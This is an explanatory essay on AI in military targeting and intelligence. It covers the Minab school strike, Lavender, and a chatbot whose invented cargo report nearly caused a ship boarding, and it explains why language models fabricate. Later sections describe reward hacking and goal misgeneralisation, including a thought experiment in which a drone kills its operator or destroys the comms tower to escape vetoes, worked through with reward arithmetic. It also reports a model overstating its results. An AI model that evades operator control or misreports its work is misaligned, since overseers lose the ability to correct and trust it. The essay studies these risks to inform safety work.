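On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School. The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials, all anonymously. In September it reported the findings of an internal Pentagon inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's account, and The New Indian Express describes the same events stage by stage. The officials' account is detailed and mostly agrees with earlier reporting, but it does not establish how much each cause contributed.

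The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that it was still less than 100 yards from the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016 a fence ran between them, the watchtowers had gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security. Bloomberg's sources dated the dividing walls to about 2017. Whichever date is right, the building had looked like a school for roughly nine years before the strike.

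The main American targeting database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains, continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to that database. Opinio Juris discusses the testimony of a former DIA analyst, who said the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The former analyst said that in practice records went years without review, and that the agency had fully developed very few of its hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

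The Free Press Journal reports that targeting staff also relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the fence, the entrances and the painted field, so the image may have been older or too coarse. Somebody may also have mistaken the school for a military building because they expected to see one, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

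Planners had little time to find the mistake. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving them only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency" when intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

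Planners entered the site into Palantir's Maven system with its old classification, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. The target then went to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who remained confident that it was an IRGC facility. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated data.

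No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began such a programme in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's own team shrank from ten people to one. The rules did not require a review by this team.

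Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. In early April, Minab's prosecutor listed 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). This count is the easiest to check because it breaks the total down by group. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157. Some American reports in March gave higher figures, with at least 165 dead in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, but Livingstone gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead, so someone may have mistaken a total for the number of children.

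### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times. The military finished two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One American official told Cohen that the separate inquiry, led by an officer from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace that stage. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

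The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). By early December the Pentagon had still not released the report. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand it over.

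According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's representative told the UN Security Council on 24 November that American forces had used Maven and Anthropic's model Claude to prioritise targets and provide coordinates on the day of the strike. The speech relied on published reports and added no evidence about the school.

### Whether people or AI were at fault

The Minab strike can reasonably be attributed to human error, with AI playing little part. The data were wrong before any software processed them, the software only reproduced the errors, and people reviewed and approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus, a former CENTCOM commander, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

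The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade closely resembles Minab, though it involved no machine learning. An American aircraft bombed the embassy, killing three people, because planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had picked the wrong building. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

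The data in the targeting database were wrong, but the American government also held the right information. It had the analyst's note from 2019, and one of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes. Anyone could have found the school online. Part of the failure was therefore that these sources weren't connected, and connecting sources is the main purpose of a system like Maven. Maven isn't to blame for the missing note, since a program can't combine a record it has never received, but its purpose helps explain why the staff expected more than they got.

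Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting "intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. It is probably right about its contractual responsibility, because people familiar with its Pentagon contracts also said that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. But according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site, which arguably goes beyond reproducing the data, because a recommendation carries more weight than a database entry. An officer who sees both may take them for two pieces of evidence, although the recommendation depended on the same old entry.

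It also seems true that people approved the strike, and no public evidence suggests that any software launched a missile by itself. The value of their approval depends on what they checked. Suppose that five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting an outdated record. If they check independently, a bad target gets past all of them about 3 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

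If all five people who sign off on a target only compare it with the database, none of them will catch an error in the database, and five signatures protect against that error no better than one.

The premises are mostly sound, but they don't show that AI was irrelevant. Overreliance on a machine is a human error, but it can't happen without the machine. A better test is whether the same staff would have struck the school without Maven. The Belgrade case suggests they might have. But without software they might not have had 1,000 targets ready for the first day, and a building on the edge of a minor naval base could easily have been left off a shorter list. In Opinio Juris, the lawyers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue that AI turned faulty intelligence into strikes faster and removed pauses in which someone might have questioned it. That is plausible, but leaders who wanted an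 overwhelming first day would have hurried their staff with or without AI.

CNN's account complicates the finding of overreliance. If commanders bypassed warnings on the screen, they trusted the machine too little, at least on that point. Both accounts can be true, because the commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have been the staff who expected Maven to catch bad data. The two behaviours may even be connected, since an officer who believes that a later step will find outdated records has less reason to stop at a warning about them. And if most of the records on Iran were old, as the former DIA analyst suggested, a warning about old records would have appeared on so many targets that it did little to single out the school.

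### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target about every 86 seconds. Critics sometimes quote such figures as though an officer had 86 seconds to decide, but the figure is an average for the whole force. Many people worked at the same time, and they did most of the reviewing before the first missile left. The time for each review depends on how many people share the work:

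minutes per target = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ number of targets

Suppose that the reviewers at one stage each worked 30 hours in the days before the war and had 1,000 targets to get through. Fifty reviewers would have had 90 minutes per target, which is enough to open a recent satellite image and search for the building's name. Ten would have had 18 minutes per target, and a single reviewer would have had 108 seconds.

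The Pentagon has not said how many people worked at each stage, but two of these numbers, ten and one, match the size of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team before and after the cuts. Ten specialists could have sorted the target list by risk and spent longer on targets beside houses, clinics or schools, but one could not have usefully reviewed the whole list. The overall tempo is therefore a poor guide to what a typical review involved, and the number of reviewers at the stage with the fewest people matters more.

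Software also changed how people spent their time. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check that each fitted the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this took minutes, according to Zee News. Checking can improve if staff spend the saved hours looking at pictures, but at Minab they seem to have spent them on more targets.

Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing through pre-planned targets in an operation launched by choice is different from rushing under attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide because it thought a missile was coming. The building targeted in Epic Fury had been in the planners' database for more than ten years, and their own government chose the date of the attack.

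### Experiments on automation bias

It is hard to judge from one strike whether CENTCOM's staff were unusually careless, but experiments suggest that they were not. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events needing a response. They were told that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its instructions that the gauges contradicted.

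The gap between 59 and 97 percent measures omission errors, and it is the result most relevant to Minab. The students could see the information they missed, just as anyone with a recent image could see the fence and the painted field. The students stopped checking because an automated system was supposed to do it.

Students in a laboratory have little to lose, but professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments stayed normal. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. If targeting staff do the same, interviews after a mistaken strike will make the checking sound more thorough than it was. Computer logs, which the Minab investigators also examined, are better evidence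 of what people opened and for how long.

Other researchers have studied decisions to kill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants saw aerial pictures in quick succession, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. They then had to say which kind one of the pictures had shown, and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which the researchers had set at random, and the participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. The cost is easy to work out for an imaginary participant who is right 70 percent of the time and gives way in 60 percent of disagreements:

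right and stayed: 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28
wrong and switched: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
right in the end: 0.46

On the disputed pictures, this person would do slightly worse than chance. The study's design exaggerates the problem, though, because the pictures went by so fast that participants had reason to doubt their own memory, and it is sensible to listen to a second opinion when unsure. An analyst with an hour and a sharp photograph is in a stronger position, but one with 108 seconds is in much the same position as the participants.

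Experience with AI changes how far people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may respond differently. But the number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, so many of them had used it for less than a year. A short introductory course could leave such users with just enough knowledge to trust it too much.

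### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also brought more public information into its targeting and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The new tools have already found some anomalies, a person familiar with them told Bloomberg.

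The changes show that these checks were technically possible within a few months of the strike. It would be unfair to Palantir to treat the changes as an admission that Maven should have had the checks all along, because fixing something after an accident doesn't mean admitting to having caused it.

The checks may also create a new kind of overreliance. Before the strike, staff who expected Maven to find outdated records were wrong about what it did. They would now be right, but they may stop looking for outdated records themselves. Suppose that ten targets on a list are out of date and that careful analysts alone would find five. If the analysts stop looking and the tool finds eight, two outdated targets get through instead of five. If the tool finds only four, six get through. Nobody has published how many outdated records the new tools miss. Automated judgements about buildings also need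 separate testing, since one commercial model marked this school as a target in most of Vals AI's trials.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so if an analyst dismisses a flag or corrects the target only in Maven, the old entry will be there for the next planner. The 2019 note failed for a similar reason.

### Lavender and the errors an army accepts

At Minab the software passed on a classification that people had made years before. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used software to make the classifications too. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender, a machine-learning system, gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They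 said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

The officers said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its lists for general use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man, because a woman on the list had to be a mistake. That check would not reveal that a man on the list was a police officer, an aid worker, or someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

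If the sample's 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no real connection with either group, or only a loose one. That number is approximate, since a 10 percent error rate in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 14 percent. The officers did not say how many of the wrongly listed people were attacked, and the figure does not include bystanders who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

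The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. This denial seems to conflict with a talk recorded in 2023, in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes using machine learning to find Hamas commanders during the 2021 fighting (The Guardian, *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists*, 2024). The officer also stressed that people made the decisions, and the talk came before the war in Gaza, so it doesn't establish how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

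Later reporting also supports the officers' claim that the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, found that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The error rate and the 20-second reviews have weaker support because both come from the officers themselves. The officers' independent descriptions make these claims credible but are not measurements.

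If the account is correct, it is not obvious that Lavender's mistakes were unintended. As with the "acceptable levels" in the American directive, nobody wanted any particular error, but commanders knew the error rate and went ahead. It would be misleading to call 3,700 such errors accidents in the same sense as the second Patriot shootdown.

Every army that fires accepts some rate of error, so whether Israel's army accepted one matters less than whether it could have lowered the rate with reasonable effort. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people on the list would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 15 working days for 50 analysts. The analysts would have missed some mistakes, and people on the list may have moved in the meantime. Still, that is little staff time for an army of Israel's size, which could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each person.

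Nobody has reported that the Pentagon set an error rate for its targets in Iran. But the former DIA analyst said the agency's leaders knew the database was going out of date and thought the level of maintenance was acceptable. By accepting that level of maintenance, they also accepted a rate of error they hadn't measured.

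## Language models that invent intelligence

An outdated database entry misled planners at Minab. A language model can also fabricate a statement that appears in none of its sources. In spring 2026, a false claim of this kind about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led American forces to board the ship.

### Why language models fabricate

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula that image recognisers use, and selects one of the likelier tokens. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on real documents and adjusts its weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

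loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose a language model is completing the text "Crate 14 contains", and it gives "pumps" a probability of 0.5, "centrifuges" 0.3 and "unidentified" 0.01. It will almost always name a specific item, even if its input has no information about the crate's contents. The model was trained to produce text that resembles real documents, and real cargo reports nearly always name what a crate contains. A question that mentions Iran and uranium also makes "centrifuges" more likely, whatever is in the crate.

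In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why some facts are harder to learn than others. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur millions of times, but it can only memorise a person's birthday, which follows no pattern. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

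Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × penalty

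With a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.9. OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models from 2025. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 percent. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

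Those models answered from memory. An analyst usually gives a model documents to work from, which helps, but the model can still invent details where the documents have gaps.

Fabrication and outdated data need different remedies, and searching the sources for the false statement shows which one occurred. At Minab, the targeting database contained the false statement, and newer records would have corrected it. If no source contains the statement, the model added it, and better records may not help. Deception requires that a model had the right information and produced a falsehood because of the effect it would have on the reader. Nothing in the reporting on the Chinese ship points to that.

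### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI rewrite that answer in the layout of a normal intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

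The United States was at war with Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear programme, and its forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off.

All of this comes from sources CNN did not name. According to Israel National News, four of them said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party and only two the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The number of sources makes it likely that something close to this happened, but how the chatbot went wrong is less certain because nobody has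 published the analyst's questions or the chatbot's answers.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promoted for research and formatting documents. The analyst used AI for both tasks, but there is no evidence that the tool was GenAI.mil.

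Dozens of news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Some added or changed details. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* says the supposed components were going to Iran, while *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* calls the components "nuclear arms".

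The retellings also disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the public and secret sources. Most say the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. If the analyst chose the material, a one-sided selection may have made the chatbot more likely to report weapons. If the software searched government databases itself, it may have linked a report about another ship or shipment to this one.

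Outsiders don't know what the cargo was, so they also can't tell how large the chatbot's error was. Vacuum pumps, carbon fibre and high-strength aluminium have both industrial and nuclear uses. The manifest may have listed pumps that the chatbot described as centrifuge parts, or it may have listed nothing resembling the items in the report. Either would be fabrication in the sense of a false statement presented as fact. But calling pumps centrifuge parts would be a bad inference that a tired analyst might also make, and it would be much harder to catch by reading the manifest than an invented item.

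American intelligence has made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found no such chemicals. The dispute embarrassed Washington and angered Beijing but did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, though far from certain to start another war.

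### Why the report was believed

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The format partly explains why. In the past, readers could reasonably take it as a rough sign that someone had done the checking, because a standard intelligence report took time to write, and a person who had spent an afternoon on one had normally read the sources.

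AI weakens that sign because it can produce the format in seconds from any text. An office might send out 100 reports a month, 95 of them checked against their sources. If AI lets the staff add 100 unchecked reports in the same format, the share of checked reports falls to less than half, and readers cannot tell which ones were checked. In the ship case, the second use of AI could not have caught the error unless the analyst had asked the program to go back to the manifest, because it otherwise had only the findings and a template to work from. A program used this way may also make findings sound firmer, for example by cutting a "possibly" that does not suit the template.

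When an error circulates widely, it can also look like two separate reports, as with fused sensor data. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is harder to notice when a chatbot blends dozens of documents into one fluent paragraph.

The analyst worked under pressures that many colleagues share. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the demand for fast reports, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The military and the intelligence agencies use many tools and have no single rule for verifying their output. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the models even when they knew the answer was wrong. The pilots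 and students in older experiments showed the same overreliance, but a language model, unlike a warning light, can also supply a page of plausible reasons for a false conclusion.

One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools spread, but nobody has said how many. Officials caught the error about the ship because it led to an armed operation, which people examine closely. A false sentence in a routine report about a port or a minor official would attract much less attention, so the known cases are probably a small and unusual sample.

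### Confirmation without invention

A model can also mislead an analyst with genuine documents. A former AI adviser to US Central Command has warned that a model asked to support a hunch can return thousands of items that support it.

Suppose that an analyst suspects a shipping company of smuggling and asks a model to find support in a million intercepted messages. If 0.3 percent of them mention a changed destination, a cash payment or loading at night, the model returns 3,000 items. Their value depends on a comparison:

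strength of evidence = chance of finding this much if the hunch is right ÷ chance of finding this much if it is wrong

If an honest company of the same size would also produce about 3,000 such messages, the ratio is close to one and the analyst has learned almost nothing, even though the list looks like overwhelming evidence. Before AI, an analyst might have found 20 such messages in a week of reading, along with many dull ones that suggested an ordinary business. An analyst whose search returns only the supporting messages never sees the dull ones.

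This happens partly because the analyst asks only for supporting evidence. But language models also tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. Defense One cites a February 2026 Princeton study which found that a popular chatbot's ordinary behaviour gave people false confidence and kept them from moving beyond their existing beliefs. The study did not concern intelligence work, where colleagues and supervisors may challenge an analyst's conclusions. Still, a supervisor who asks for evidence and receives 3,000 authentic messages will find it hard to object.

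Something like this may have happened with the ship if the analyst already suspected a nuclear cargo and asked about it. The published accounts don't give the wording of the analyst's question.

### Traceable sources and independent checks

Fabrication does less harm when the user can test the output quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes fabricated data. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its output, which slowed them down, but they could test a password in seconds. A claim about a sealed container at sea is harder to test. The obvious way is to board the ship, which is the action the report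 nearly caused.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). Their letter covers both Minab and the ship, and they ask whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting have stayed secret. They also argue that strong professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report an agency sends out. No standard has ever achieved that for human errors, so a more realistic aim is to catch the errors that could lead to the use of force. On 29 October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to President Trump about the use of chatbots (FedScoop, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked for a briefing by 11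 November, including on how the White House keeps records of AI prompts and outputs. Such records would let investigators settle most of the open questions about the ship.

The most common proposal is traceability, which means linking each statement in a report to the passage that supports it. The Pentagon's principles already call for AI to be traceable (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The CIA's Osiris, a chatbot for unclassified material that thousands of analysts were using by 2024, already writes annotated summaries (Fortune, 2024).

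Evidence from law suggests that links to sources help but are not enough. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that look up documents and cite them. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17 to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4, a general model working without those documents. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the statement. The tests date from 2024, and current tools would probably do better, but somebody still has to open the link and check the source. Links also do not protect against selective confirmation, because all 3,000 of them would work.

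The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method to counter selective confirmation by making analysts look for contrary evidence. In this method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, they list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Experimental support for it is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those taught the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. A model could follow the steps more faithfully, for instance by running the same search on ten honest shipping companies, but this would also need testing.

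Others want to restrict which tools are used. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, said in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably should not have been used for it. In the same article, Tyler Saltsman recommends small military models that run without an internet connection, which his company, EdgeRunner AI, sells. Such models may protect secrets better, but they still produce likely words, and one trained on military text could write a very convincing false report.

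Independent confirmation is the safeguard most likely to have worked in this case, since officials stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence. Having a person read the manifest, or looking at a photograph of the cargo being loaded, is a better check than asking a chatbot. Asking the same chatbot again would not be independent, and a different one may make the same error if it reads the same documents. The officials made their check with aircraft already in the air, so a similar check before the report went out would probably not have taken long.

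## Systems that pursue a goal their makers did not intend

A misaligned system pursues an objective other than the intended one. "Pursues" here means, without implying a mind, that the system's actions keep leading to the same kind of result when circumstances change, because training strengthened the actions that led there. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot that misdescribed the Chinese ship's cargo was not doing this and was only producing a likely answer to a question.

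A misaligned system can be very good at what it does, so the usual remedy of making a system more capable is risky. Greater capability helps a program that confuses silos with launchers. But a targeting system that has learned to seek the wrong things may only get better at finding them, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

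### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Many AI systems that take actions, from robots to language-model agents, learn by reinforcement. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Designers therefore have to express what they want as a reward. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system earns a high reward without achieving what the designers intended.

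In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object. On screen this looked like a grasp, so it earned the same reward.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to cross obstacle courses in a video game and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every course, so training favoured neither goal. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent went past it to the right-hand edge. It still crossed the obstacles well, so the failure was not due to a lack of skill.

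If designers notice specification gaming, they can fix it by changing the score. To fix goal misgeneralisation, they have to change the training situations, for instance by moving the coin around, which requires them to guess which coincidences the system might have learned. An image recogniser that treats pale sand as a sign of a launcher has also learned a coincidence, so there is no sharp line between goal misgeneralisation and misrecognition. The idea of a wrong goal is most useful for systems that take a sequence of many steps, because all the steps can serve that goal.

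### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known military example of misalignment is a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

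An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run such a simulation, as Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports. Hamilton then said he "misspoke" and had described a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to know the outcome was plausible.

To test that last remark, suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator vetoes strikes on four because civilians are nearby.

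Obey the vetoes: 6 × 10 = 60
Kill the operator and destroy every site: 10 × 10 = 100

Early in training the drone's actions are close to random, and over thousands of simulated missions a few shots hit the operator's post. Those missions tend to score higher, so training makes such shots more likely. The drone does not need to resent the operator or know what an operator is for this to happen. The designers then add a penalty of 100 points for killing the operator.

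Kill the operator: 100 − 100 = 0
Obey the vetoes: 60
Destroy the tower: 100

The penalty makes one method unprofitable and leaves the reason for using it in place:

gain from blocking the veto = (vetoed sites × points per site) − penalty for the method used

Here the gain is 40 minus the penalty, so any method with a penalty below 40 scores higher than obeying. If the designers protect the tower too, the drone can score 100 by flying behind a hill where the radio signal does not reach, or by firing before the operator has time to answer.

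The designers could instead award 10 points for every veto the drone obeys. An obedient drone would then also score 100, so it would gain nothing by blocking the veto. But proposing a hospital and accepting the refusal would score as much as destroying a launcher, with less risk of being shot down. The drone would therefore have a reason to propose targets it expects to be refused.

A better reward subtracts 50 points for each strike on a site that the operator would have vetoed, whether or not the veto arrived. Destroying everything then scores 100 − 4 × 50 = −100. This works in a simulator, where the programmers know which sites are off limits. In a real war nobody has a complete list, which is a large part of why the operator is there. The drone would have to learn from examples what an operator would forbid, which replaces specification gaming with a risk of goal misgeneralisation. If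 every forbidden site in training stood beside a road, for example, the drone might learn to avoid strikes near roads.

The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, written before the correction, raises the good objection that programmers could make attacks on friendly forces impossible instead of just deducting points for them. They could do this with geofencing, for example, which bars a weapon from certain areas. The arithmetic also depends on the drone being allowed to fire unless the operator objects, as in the Patriot's automatic mode. If the drone needed fresh approval for each site, killing the operator would limit its score to what it had already earned. It could then score more only by winning more approvals, perhaps by filming sites from angles that hide the civilians, which is the same trick the robotic arm used.

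The simulation would also have to represent the operator and the tower as objects that a missile can destroy. A simpler simulator would generate the vetoes in code, leaving the drone no operator or tower to attack. Hamilton's outcome is therefore plausible for a badly designed system, and the thought experiment is good evidence that penalising particular methods does not remove the incentive behind them. It cannot show how often real drones would learn such behaviour.

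### The argument in *Off Target*

The case for worrying about military misalignment is stronger for frontier models than for drones like Hamilton's, because there are real incidents to examine. The argument in the CNAS paper has four premises:

1. Frontier models sometimes pursue objectives that their developers did not intend.
2. Armed forces are adopting these models.
3. War differs from the conditions in which developers test them.
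4. As the models improve, armed forces will give them more data, tools and authority.

The paper concludes that armed forces should expect some misaligned behaviour where it could do serious harm, and that trust will replace ability as the main limit on what they can use AI for. Its premises imply that such behaviour is more likely but do not establish how likely, so a great deal depends on how often it occurs.

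The paper gives a reason to expect current training methods to produce unintended goals. Since late 2024, a growing share of AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as passing a set of software tests. This training strengthens any behaviour that passes the tests, including exploiting loopholes in them.

### Cheating by frontier models

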